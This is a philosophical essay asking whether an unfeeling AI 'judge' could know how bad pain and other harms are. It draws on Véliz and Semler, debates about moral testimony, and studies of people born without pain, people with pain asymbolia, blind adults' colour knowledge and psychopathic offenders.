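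The judge, with its table of weights, fits this description well. But someone can know that a thing is valuable without valuing it. A concert manager with no ear for music may know from critics which of two violinists is better. So even if Véliz is right about valuing, the judge could know that burn pain is bad. She also claims that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing pain from experience, which is closer to the question. Her main support is the moral laboratory, which describes how people usually think about harm, but there may be other ways to think about it.

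Véliz also predicts that machines would make mistakes. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the machine would go wrong again in the next unforeseen case. This is a good objection to a machine that follows a list of rules, but the judge has read many accounts of people accepting pain for something they cared about more. Véliz could reply that it has merely learned subtler substitutes for suffering. That may be true, but a nurse also has to judge patients' suffering from their faces, voices and words.

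She also worries that if we treat algorithms as responsible, the people who build and use them will escape blame. This is a reason to be careful about whom we hold responsible, but it has no bearing on what a machine could know.

A French-language critic of Véliz uses groups as a counterexample to her claim that moral agency requires sentience. We say that a philosophy department wants to attract good researchers, and we blame states for supporting crimes against humanity. According to the critic, a group has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to the group as a whole makes sense of its behaviour. Since groups feel nothing, moral agency would not require sentience. This may refute the claim as Véliz states it, but it gives the judge little support. A hospital may know that burns are terrible, but its knowledge comes from the people who run it, and they have felt pain.

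### Semler's robot

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) asks us to imagine a robot with every capacity that a moral agent needs, except that we cannot make it conscious. She argues that it could still act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. By consciousness she means experience of any kind, not just pain and pleasure, so her conclusion would cover zombies as well as Vulcans. The robot could still use information in memory and reasoning, which she thinks every moral agent must be able to do.

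Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, but believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything. Semler thinks many desires don't feel like anything either, such as wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard. So the robot could believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help for that reason. Véliz would deny that the robot wants anything. For Semler, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whereas Véliz follows Hume in thinking that moral motivation comes from sentiments.

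According to Semler, someone can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any, as long as they know that it is rough. Pain is a harder case, but she points out that we think about other people's pain without feeling it, using what she calls a third-personal concept. A being that had only this concept would not fully possess the concept of pain, but nobody fully possesses any concept. Semler thinks this being would possess enough of the concept to know its obligations, because it would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do.

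A defender of the acquaintance view could object that our third-personal concept depends on our own pain, as when the nurse thinks of a patient's burn as something like her own scald. If so, it isn't clear how much of the concept someone who had never felt anything could have.

Raffaele Rodogno, whose argument Semler discusses, makes a similar objection about wrongness. He thinks we can use the concept correctly only if we have mastered when certain emotions are appropriate. He imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but he thinks she can't grasp why some colours make people calm or tired, because those connections depend on how the colours look. Someone without moral emotions would likewise miss part of what it is for an act to be wrong.

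Semler replies that this standard is too high, since it would be odd to deny that the blind woman has a concept of red just because she can't make a few inferences. Philosophers who argue about Mary usually assume that she has the concept before she leaves her room. Semler also thinks the blind woman could make the missing inferences in other ways. She could learn that blue calms people, study what happens in their brains, or guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Finally, Semler points out that a zombie would use the concept of wrongness exactly as humans do.

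The first reply seems right, and the second is right about colours that people have already described. The argument from zombies is the weakest. Zombies function like humans by definition, so they use the word "wrong" as we do. But this shows that they have the concept only if having a concept means being able to use it. Semler requires the use to be sophisticated. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. But none of her requirements involves experience, so people who believe that feeling is part of the concept of harm have little reason to be persuaded.

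A zombie is also a poor model for the judge, because something in a zombie works just as pain works in us. When it touches a hot stove, it pulls its hand away, protects the burn and is more careful next time. The judge has nothing that works like pain. So even if zombies understood harm perfectly, this would show only that a being can understand harm without experience, not that it can learn about harm from books.

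### Responding to reasons and understanding them

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and being able to change one's decision when the reasons change. The judge seems able to do all three. It can see from the notes that a patient in the burns ward is in severe pain, count this as a reason to send the anaesthetist there, and choose the other ward instead if it learns that the patient is already unconscious.

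Véliz thinks that responding to reasons also requires feeling their pull. Semler answers that people sometimes have to decide against their feelings, and that fear, frustration and self-interest often mislead them. This supports her claim that feeling isn't necessary. But she says little about how the robot would learn how much each reason should count, which the judge most needs to know to choose between the wards.

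For moral understanding, Semler uses a list of abilities from Alison Hills, her other supervisor. Suppose it is wrong to leave the burned patient untreated because the pain is severe and easy to relieve. On Hills's account, someone who understands why this is wrong can usually:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude that it is wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that the pain is severe and easy to relieve;
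4. draw the right conclusion from similar facts about another case, such as a patient with kidney stones;
5. give the right explanation when they know only that leaving the burned patient untreated is wrong;
6. give the right explanation when they know only that leaving the patient with kidney stones untreated is wrong.

Semler argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness. The fourth is probably the hardest for the judge, but new cases like that of the divers' worm would show whether the judge has it.

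Philosophers who accept all this may still doubt that the list is complete. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa objects that the list can't explain why first-hand experience is important for moral understanding. Semler replies that on Sliwa's own account, feelings are only one of several ways to understand that something is wrong, but concedes that the robot's understanding might be less rich than ours. The judge could therefore have all six abilities and explain that the pain is severe, yet still lack grasp because it doesn't fully appreciate what that means.

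Semler is arguing only about what could exist. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that the AI systems of the time lacked moral understanding. She adds that even a machine that was a moral agent would be unsuited to some roles in the moral community because it lacked consciousness.

### Believing that something is wrong because someone says so

Semler says the robot would know that causing pain is bad, but she doesn't explain how it would learn this. The obvious answer is that someone would tell it. Philosophers disagree about whether being told is a good way to learn moral truths.

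Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys the debate. It seems fine to ask a friend whether animals can suffer and simply believe the answer, but odder to do the same with whether eating them is wrong. One explanation is that moral knowledge is a skill, like swimming, which we can't acquire just by being told things. Hills replies that some of it is a skill, but that we can still learn from someone else that we should be kind and not patronising. Another explanation is that we can't understand a moral claim unless we know why it is true. But we can understand "that remark was unkind" without knowing what was unkind about it. McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, likewise argues that moral testimony can justify beliefs in the same way as any other testimony.

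*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that when relying on moral testimony seems odd, something other than the reliance explains it. For example, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save it. This is odd because he needed to ask, not because he took the friend's advice. Eleanor's question is reasonable, but thoughtful people disagree about it, and another trustworthy friend might have told her the opposite. She is like someone who believes one expert's claim that their painting is a Monet when equally good experts think it is a fake.

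Sliwa's account suggests that the judge could more easily learn that harms matter than how to weigh them. Hardly anyone disputes that a night of severe burn pain is bad, so the judge can safely take people's word for it. But people may well disagree about how many backaches it outweighs, and if they do, the judge can't just believe whichever witness it happens to ask.

The judge also has to decide whom to trust. Sarah McGrath argues that we can't check whether someone is good at moral judgement without relying on our own. Sliwa answers that we also can't check other people's eyesight without using our senses, or their mathematics without doing some mathematics. This is a good answer for most people, but the judge may have no moral judgements of its own to start from. It could still compare what many independent witnesses say, and find that almost all condemn torture and almost none condemn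 anaesthetics. Young children also have to start by trusting others, and Hills notes that most philosophers think this is permissible.

Even if Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong, she seems to lack something, which Hills and the philosopher Laura Callahan think is understanding. According to Hills, a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. However, Sliwa points out that a friend can also tell us *why* an act is wrong. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that some testimony can provide understanding. In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes teaching that gives the pupil second-hand knowledge from teaching that gives first-hand knowledge. The judge has read far more than one friend's bare verdict. If patients and philosophers have explained enough cases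 to it, it may be able to explain new ones itself.

Others think that someone who relies on moral testimony may lack feeling. Fletcher defends a view of this kind in *Moral Testimony*. Robert Howell, whose view Hills discusses, considers someone who learns from a trusted friend that it is right to give a lot of money to the needy. This person may have no inclination to give, and may not "just see" that giving is right, as most people do. Hills replies that people who do just see it may not care much either, and that trusting a friend could be a first step towards caring.

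The judge can't take that step if it will never feel anything. But Howell accepts that people who rely on testimony in this way have the knowledge. He thinks their reliance reveals or causes a fault in their character. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, accepts that testimony provides only knowledge, not understanding, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on testimony. So the main accounts of what is missing are compatible with the judge knowing that burn pain is bad.

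### Harms that people know only by report

People rely on testimony about harm more than they may realise. A doctor has had only a few of the conditions in a medical textbook. Semler points out that someone who has always lived safely in one country can know that being a refugee is bad and should affect how we treat people, and that a man can learn from women what they face at work. She also quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who thinks that members of oppressed groups usually know more about their oppression, but that outsiders could in principle learn the same things. On this view, the fact that someone was hurt, "and perhaps how much", matters more than exactly how it felt.

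The philosopher Karen Jones describes someone in this position. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and can recognise blatant examples, but he often can't see why the women he knows call a particular man sexist. Jones thinks he should believe them anyway. He can then know from their testimony that the man is sexist, but he may have to ask again the next time.

This suggests an argument for the description view. If people can learn about depression, exile and childbirth from reports, without having experienced them, the judge could presumably learn about each of these harms in the same way, and therefore about all of them.

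The last step is doubtful. We can learn any one word of a foreign language from a dictionary written in that language if we know enough of the others. But someone who knew none of the words could not learn the language from the dictionary alone, because every definition would consist of words they didn't know. Similarly, perhaps people can learn about any particular harm from reports only because they have felt other harms. This is why Véliz can allow that someone who has never given birth understands the pain of childbirth, while denying that a being without feelings could.

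Semler argues that this reply overstates the role of our own experience. If Mel has been sad but never depressed, and claims to understand depression on that basis, a depressed person could fairly object. We also know that it is wrong to make octopuses suffer, although we can't imagine what their suffering is like. Semler concludes that our own experience doesn't explain how we understand such harms.

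These examples don't quite establish that. Mel's sadness isn't enough for her to understand depression, but she might understand it even less if she had never been sad. And when we say that an octopus is suffering, we may mean that it feels something unpleasant, in the sense we know from our own experience. Semler acknowledges that everyone in her examples is conscious, and she calls her claim about beings with no consciousness partly speculative. Her fallback is that her opponents must explain why a little pain would help someone understand every other kind of harm. The comparison with the dictionary at least begins to explain this.

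The judge is better off than someone with only a dictionary, though, because patients connect their pain with many things that the judge can know about without feeling anything. They say that the pain came from boiling water, that they screamed when a nurse changed the dressing, that they couldn't think about their children, and that they would have given up a year's salary for an hour without it. The judge can use these facts to begin to understand the language of pain. It can also learn something about the pain's severity, since what people would give up to avoid a harm is some evidence of how bad it is, but it can't learn from these facts what the pain is like.

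Experience does anchor reports, but other facts can too. The nurse's experience probably helps her grasp harms more than it helps her know about them. It may even mislead her about their weight if, like Mel, she assumes that a severe harm is just more of a mild one she has felt.

### A community in which nobody feels

The judge learns from people who have felt pain, but we can also imagine a community made up entirely of beings like the judge. They have no affect, have never met anyone who has it, and have no human books. They live in a meadow full of hares, which feel pain but can't talk about it.

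These beings could not learn from one another that the hares' injuries are bad unless one of them had first found it out in some other way. A person can pass on knowledge without having it. A clerk who thinks that burn patients exaggerate can still copy their accounts accurately, and a judge can learn from the copies how bad the pain was. But if nobody had known this to begin with, it is hard to see how the judge could learn it from the copies. Semler suggests that a being without emotions could acquire moral concepts from examples or definitions, but nobody in this community could supply them.

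One of them might reach the idea by reasoning, as people do with unfelt harms such as the father's forged letters. The community might notice that an injured hare can't do what it was trying to do, and conclude that it has lost something. But they may lack the idea that this loss is *bad*, and not just something hares avoid. Even if they reached that idea, they would not know that the injury also hurts.

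Zombies would write the same memoirs and moral philosophy as we do, but they would feel nothing. If the judge read only their books, it would wrongly conclude that nights on the zombies' burns ward were agony. Human readers would make the same mistake, but they would still know that some burns hurt, because their own had. The judge's knowledge of felt harm depends on the fact that some of the people who wrote its books really did suffer.

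The description view could still be right about the judge. Historians know about battles that nobody now alive saw, although somebody had to see them. If the beings in the meadow found a human library, they could learn that burns hurt and that this is bad, and they might reasonably conclude that burns are bad for hares too. But suppose the hares caught a new disease that made them lie still and silent. The beings might not be able to learn from the library whether the hares were in agony or asleep, and nobody in the meadow could tell them, whereas the judge could ask a patient in a hospital.

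## People born without pain or without sight

No real person is quite in the judge's position, but a few people have to judge harms of a kind they have never felt. Schon, Parker and Woods (2018), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, describe an extremely rare condition in which people are born unable to feel pain from heat, inflammation or anything else that normally hurts. Like Kahane's imagined newcomer to pain, they have never felt it, but their first burn doesn't hurt. If people had to feel pain to know how much it hurts others, these patients should be poor judges of other people's injuries.

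### Rating other people's injuries

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared patients born unable to feel pain with people who feel pain normally. According to the blog post *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), none of the twelve patients grimaced, pulled away or felt any discomfort when researchers pricked, pinched or pressed hard on them, or exposed their skin to temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

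The participants read short descriptions of events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated from 1 to 10 how painful each would be. The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the controls', and the patients were about as likely to see pain in people's faces. Then everyone watched clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder falling on his back or a gymnast falling from the horizontal bar. Viewers could not see the victims' faces or hear them cry out. The patients rated these injuries as significantly less painful than the controls did, their ratings varied more, and they found the clips less upsetting.

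The patients may have done well on the descriptions because they had spent years hearing other people talk about dentists and mosquitoes. The clips were harder because the viewers had to work out for themselves how much a particular fall hurt. The judge usually has the easier task, since it reads notes in which somebody has already described the harm. It would have the harder task if a burned patient were awake but paralysed, and so could not react.

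Nobody measured how much the skateboarder's back really hurt, so the controls may have overestimated the pain and the patients may have been closer to the truth. But the controls had felt pain from falls themselves, so it is more likely that the patients underestimated it.

A judge that underestimates pain only when the victim shows no reaction gets the ratio between harms wrong, which can lead it to choose wrongly. Suppose the burned patient lies silent while the four patients with backache groan. The judge counts the burned patient's pain as 6 instead of 10 but correctly counts the backaches as 8 in total, so it sends the anaesthetist to the wrong ward.

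### Making up for missing pain with empathy

Danziger and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure how readily each person feels what others are feeling. Patients and controls had similar scores. Among the patients, those who scored higher on empathy saw more pain in the faces and the clips, but there was no such link among the controls. One explanation is that people who have never felt pain have to imagine what the victim is going through, which the more empathetic ones do better, while the controls can draw on their own experience of pain, however empathetic they are. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people without pain may greatly underestimate the pain of others when emotional cues are missing, unless they have enough empathy to make up for it.

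This is plausible, but a correlation among twelve people could easily be a fluke, and finding no correlation among the controls is only weak evidence that the groups differ. Even if the correlation is real, empathy may not be what improves the patients' estimates. Patients who care more about others may have asked more questions about pain over the years and so learned more about it.

If the explanation is right, it is a problem for the judge, because the patients use other feelings to make up for the pain they cannot feel. The least empathetic patients, who are the most like the judge, gave the lowest ratings. This supports the acquaintance view about weighing harms, though even these patients presumably knew that breaking an ankle hurts. The problem is smaller for a judge that works mainly from descriptions, because Danziger and colleagues report the link between empathy and ratings for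 the faces and the clips, which participants had to interpret for themselves.

### What brain scans add

In 2009 Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls. *Brain-imaging technique can be used to assess empathy*, a report from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, explains what they expected to find. Two brain areas, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, are active both when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain. Many researchers took this to mean that we understand other people's pain by simulating it with our own pain system. If so, these areas should have been less active in the patients.

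The participants looked at images of body parts in painful situations, and then of faces showing pain, and tried to imagine how each person felt. The two areas responded normally in the patients. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that the researchers suggested these areas respond to how distressing a scene is, rather than simulating the pain itself. These areas are also involved in grief and in the hurt of being excluded, so the patients may have drawn on those experiences instead.

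However, more activity in the two areas went with more physical arousal in the controls but not in the patients. Among the patients, those with higher empathy scores had stronger responses in midline brain areas that people use to take another person's perspective. The researchers see this as a sign of how the patients compensate.

The scans don't show that the patients felt what the controls felt, or that they would judge injuries equally well. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* discusses other explanations for the normal responses. The patients may have worked out how the person felt, and this may then have activated the two areas. The areas may respond to anything that seems important, painful or not. Or the patients' brains may have developed differently because they never felt pain. In the paper's own experiment, using hypnosis to reduce people's sensitivity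 to pain also reduced their brain responses to seeing others in pain. This suggests that people who can feel pain do use their own pain system when they see others suffer, even if people born without pain can manage in another way.

Later writers seem mostly to have reinterpreted Danziger's two small studies rather than tested more patients. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, uses the scans as evidence that feeling with others and working out what they feel depend on different brain areas. *Pain suffering and the self* adds that when people born without a limb see someone injure the corresponding limb, areas linked with emotional empathy become active. The paper suggests that simply thinking about another person's pain can cause distress. This agrees with Danziger's view that people can respond emotionally to a pain they have never felt, but it doesn't show how accurately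 they judge it.

*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* found that people with complete spinal cord injuries scored lower than healthy people on empathic concern and on taking other people's perspectives. They had presumably felt ordinary pain before they were injured, so the low scores can't be due to never having felt it. Those with chronic pain were also less inclined to respond helpfully to others, so being in more pain apparently doesn't always make people more responsive to the pain of others.

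### What these patients can still feel

People born without pain still have affect. They can feel distress and grief, and they grew up with parents, friends and doctors who felt pain and talked about it. Danziger and colleagues also describe them as "largely" deprived of ordinary pain, so some may have felt a little. The studies are good evidence against the claim that only people with a normal experience of pain can know that others are in pain. But Véliz could accept all the results, because she thinks people can understand harms they have never felt as long as they have felt other harms.

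The participants also rated how *painful* the events were, not how bad they were. Someone could rate the hotness of chillies accurately without having a view on whether hot food is good. The patients surely think it is bad for other people to be in pain, but they may think so partly because they know from grief or fear what it is like to want a feeling to stop, whereas the judge has never wanted that.

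These patients also have to learn that injuries are bad for *them*. In *When Pain Isn't Painful*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, Bain says they try to avoid damaging their bodies, but find it very difficult and tend to die young. So people can know that a burn is harmful without feeling it, but this knowledge protects them less than pain would. This may be because they have to notice the danger and remember what to do about it, whereas pain gets people's attention even when they aren't thinking about injuries.

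### Feeling pain without minding it

People with pain asymbolia feel pain but don't seem to mind it. The condition usually follows a stroke or another brain injury. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases since Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first in 1928. Bain explains that when doctors pinched or pricked these patients or gave them electric shocks, the patients reported pain but said it didn't bother them. They didn't wince or pull away. They also ignored threats. One man recognised the horn of an approaching truck but did nothing, and the truck almost ran him over. *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six patients, five of whom did not react to verbal threats. The patients also seemed unable to learn how to protect themselves.

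Philosophers disagree about what these patients have lost. According to *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, Nikola Grahek thought that ordinary pain combines a sensation with an affective part, and that the patients have only the sensation. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that they have stopped caring about their bodies in general, which would also explain why the man ignored the truck. Bain combines these ideas, suggesting that pain is unpleasant because it presents damage to the body as bad for us, and that it can't do this for someone who doesn't care about their body. Others deny that the patients feel pain at all, but Duval and Klein (2025) argue that their reasons are weak.

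If Bain is right, someone could be acquainted with the sensation of pain without learning anything about its badness. Suppose engineers gave the judge the pain of an asymbolic patient. It would learn what a burn feels like to someone who doesn't mind it, but it would still have to take other people's word for why they mind. So defenders of the acquaintance view should say the judge needs to know what the unpleasantness of pain is like, not just the sensation.

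Researchers have concentrated on how people with asymbolia react to their own pain and to threats against themselves, but it would also be useful to know how well they judge other people's pain. The man who ignored the truck might still have pulled a child out of its way. Klein's account allows for this, because someone who no longer cares about their own body could still care about other people's.

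Even a good study of this question would be hard to interpret. The patients felt ordinary pain before their brain injuries, so defenders of the acquaintance view could attribute good judgments to memory. Bad judgments might result from some other effect of the injury. Schilder and Stengel's patient also had a language disorder, and some of Berthier's patients had a distorted sense of their own bodies. It is also unclear which injury causes the condition. All six of Berthier's patients had damage to the insula, but *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that the damage often extended into neighbouring areas and that nobody had replicated the finding.

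### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth are closer to the judge in one way than people who lack only pain. They have never experienced any colour, just as the judge has never had any feelings. *Aligning sensations* quotes John Locke's 1690 story about a blind man who studied hard and then announced that he understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought this was the best anyone could do with a definition alone.

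Blind people know a lot about colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) mentions a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who understood that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. Blind adults know that red is similar to orange and that both are unlike blue and green.

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether blind people learn what things look like by memorising what sighted people tell them, such as that elephants are grey, or by working it out from what kind of thing something is. They asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals into groups by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how easily sighted people could put each kind of similarity into words. The score was higher when people used few words and agreed on them.

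| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants agreed with sighted participants least about animals' colour, even though colour is the easiest feature to describe. This suggests that they weren't mainly memorising descriptions. They seemed to be reasoning from the kind of animal instead. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, as most fish do, while three-quarters of the sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so here the blind participants' reasoning worked better than sight. This method doesn't work well for colour, because very different animals, such as polar bears, swans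 and sheep, can all be white.

Another explanation, also from Locke, is that blind people did worse on colour because they have no experience to connect with the word "white", whereas they know from touch what it is for something to be round. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out. If it is right, the judge may have a similar problem with every word for a feeling. But it can't be the full explanation, because blind people do learn a lot about colours.

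Blind people do especially well when there is a reason for something's colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study by Kim's team, with 20 blind and 19 sighted participants. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar predictions about unfamiliar objects on an imaginary island, such as green gems that the islanders used for power, and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. Hills thinks understanding is made up of abilities like these, which include explaining a fact and drawing conclusions about new cases.

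Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects would have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*). Both groups gave a book of fairy tales more colours than an instruction manual, and one blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. Participants' estimates correlated with other people's ratings of how useful it would be for each object to have many colours, at 0.82 for blind participants and 0.84 for sighted ones. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people infer how colourful an object is from what its maker wanted it to do. Some facts still have to be memorised, such as that school buses are yellow.

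### How far the comparison with harm goes

The judge could probably work out many facts about harm in the same way. If it knows what a violinist does with her hands, it can infer that burning them would be worse for her than for most people. But how much a harm hurts is often as hard to predict as the colour of a polar bear. A paper cut does little damage but hurts a lot, while a tumour can grow for months without hurting. A judge that estimated pain from damage would make the same kind of mistake as someone who thinks that hippos have fur. It would need to remember what patients say about each condition, but it has read the medical literature and may remember far more of it than any person could.

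A more worrying result is that people can know something but make little use of it. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which blind people gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging how similar things were, even if they knew that bananas are yellow. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants in this study could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. The judge might similarly know that burns are agonising but give this too little weight when deciding where to send the anaesthetist.

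However, the blind participants weren't wrong to give colour little weight. There is no correct way to sort fruit, and colour is not much use to people who can't see it. The judge has no use for pain relief either, but it should still give weight to how much pain the patients are in. So the study shows that people can know about something they have never experienced and give it little weight, but not that they would do this when they had good reason to give it more.

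We also learn little about grasp from the colour studies. Someone who correctly explains why the islanders' gems are all green may still have no idea what green looks like, and none of the tests could detect this. And if Kauppinen is right, grasping that a burn is bad involves more than grasping that a gem is green, because it includes feeling directed to do something about the burn.

Finally, it is easier to check whether blind people are right about colours than whether the judge has weighed harms correctly. Sighted people can see that polar bears are white, so a blind person who learned the colours of animals from them would get nearly every animal right. The judge can learn from patients that burns hurt more than backaches, but people who feel pain are much less reliable about how to weigh harms to different people. If the judge copied them, it might learn to do more for one named child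 than for a group of eight.

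## People who show little concern for harm

People born without pain seem to care about others about as much as anyone does, but people with psychopathy or damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often seem not to mind when others get hurt. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, guiltlessness and a lack of empathy. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down at the front of the brain, helps connect people's thoughts with their feelings. People with either condition can usually say that it is wrong to hurt others. If they know that what they say is true, then people can know that harms matter without being very concerned about them.

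Neither group is as unfeeling as the judge, though. Campos, Pasion and colleagues, in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. People in samples with higher psychopathy scores shared others' feelings less, by 0.40 standard deviations, and were slightly worse at working out what others felt, by 0.22. If scores in the more and less psychopathic groups follow bell curves of the same width, a random person from the more psychopathic group would still share others' feelings more than a random person from the other group about 39% of the time. Psychopaths and frontal patients both want things for themselves and have plenty to lose. So these cases can't test the stakes view, and even Véliz, who claims that beings without feeling cannot value anything, could accept that psychopaths value a good deal.

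### Telling moral wrongs from broken conventions

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths could tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. In a later paper, Blair explains that moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, affect other people's rights or welfare, whereas conventional wrongs, such as wearing clothes meant for the opposite sex, only break the rules that structure social life. By the age of 39 months, children can normally tell the two apart. Researchers often test this by asking whether an act would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. Young children typically say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is not.

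*Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) reports that when Blair put such questions to a small group of imprisoned psychopaths, they didn't reliably separate the two kinds of wrong, unlike the comparison group. One explanation is that people without empathy can't see a victim's suffering as a reason not to hurt them, so they see hitting someone and parking on a double yellow line as wrong in the same way, because both are against the rules.

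But the psychopaths tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, even when someone in authority allowed it. If they had thought of hitting as merely against the rules, they should have said that it was fine with permission. Blair suspected that they wanted to seem reformed in the hope of early release. If so, they gave the answers they thought would impress a psychologist, and we can learn little from those answers about what they knew. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, add that the scenarios were written for children, and that young people with psychopathic traits make the opposite mistake and call most acts permissible.

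Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the test so that nobody could score well by calling every act wrong. They told 109 imprisoned offenders, who varied in how psychopathic they were, that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to say which half. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Aharoni and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

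Levy objects that the new instructions changed the question. Blair had asked the offenders what they themselves thought, but now they were in effect being asked which acts most people would call wrong. An anthropologist can answer such a question about a society whose morality they reject. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the offenders' answers, which is what Levy would expect if the offenders were working out how other people use moral words. Offenders with more of the emotional features of psychopathy did worse, though the total psychopathy score made no difference.

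This is a good objection to treating the result as proof of moral knowledge. But Levy also suggests that psychopaths don't really believe the moral judgements they express. That doesn't follow, since someone who did believe that hitting is wrong would pass the test too. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that addressed this problem by asking some American online workers for their own verdicts and others for society's. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of what society accepts.

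### What psychopaths say they would do

Cima and colleagues used harder cases. They tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, as well as 35 healthy men. A stressful task raised cortisol, a stress hormone, in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths, which suggests that the psychopaths' emotional responses were weaker. Everyone read 21 dilemmas. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The other fourteen involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

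Fourteen psychopaths are too few to rule out a fairly large difference. Eleven of the personal dilemmas involved harming someone to benefit others, and the psychopaths' average acceptance was higher than the other groups' in eight of these, by 20–40% in four. The study asked participants "Would you X?", which is about what they would do, not whether it would be right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that people can answer these two questions differently. Cima and colleagues may be right that psychopaths know but don't care, but their study is strange evidence for this, because they rely on psychopaths saying they would *do* the same as everyone else.

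However, a larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. That gap could be due to chance, but it might mean that 0.14 is too high. But *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different components of psychopathy are linked to opposite moral decisions, so total scores may hide larger effects.

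It is also unclear whether the unusual judgements were worse. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as atypical, but a utilitarian would say it is usually correct. The standard dilemmas don't show whether someone accepts the sacrifice because it saves more lives or because they don't mind killing. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research that varies the consequences and the moral rules separately. This research links psychopathy to a weaker response to moral rules and, less consistently, to a weaker response to consequences. These findings give no reason to think that people who care less about harm are better at weighing the number of lives at stake.

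### How much weight they give to harm

Someone could correctly classify every act in these studies as right or wrong and still send the anaesthetist to the wrong ward, because classifying acts doesn't require weighing one harm against another. A few studies come closer to testing that skill.

Six of the studies that Marshall and colleagues collected used a questionnaire about which considerations people find relevant to their moral judgements. More psychopathic people gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26. The correlation was −0.17 for fairness and −0.07 for loyalty to one's group. But the correlation for harm wasn't significantly stronger than the others, so psychopathic people may find moral considerations in general less important.

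Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked offenders to judge accidental harms, and the psychopaths judged them more permissible than the others did. People who cause accidents don't mean to hurt anyone, so the main reason to condemn their actions is the harm to the victim. Young and colleagues think the psychopaths failed to appreciate the victim's experience. That would be a mistake about how much the harm counts, but many moral theories excuse accidents, so the psychopaths might have been right.

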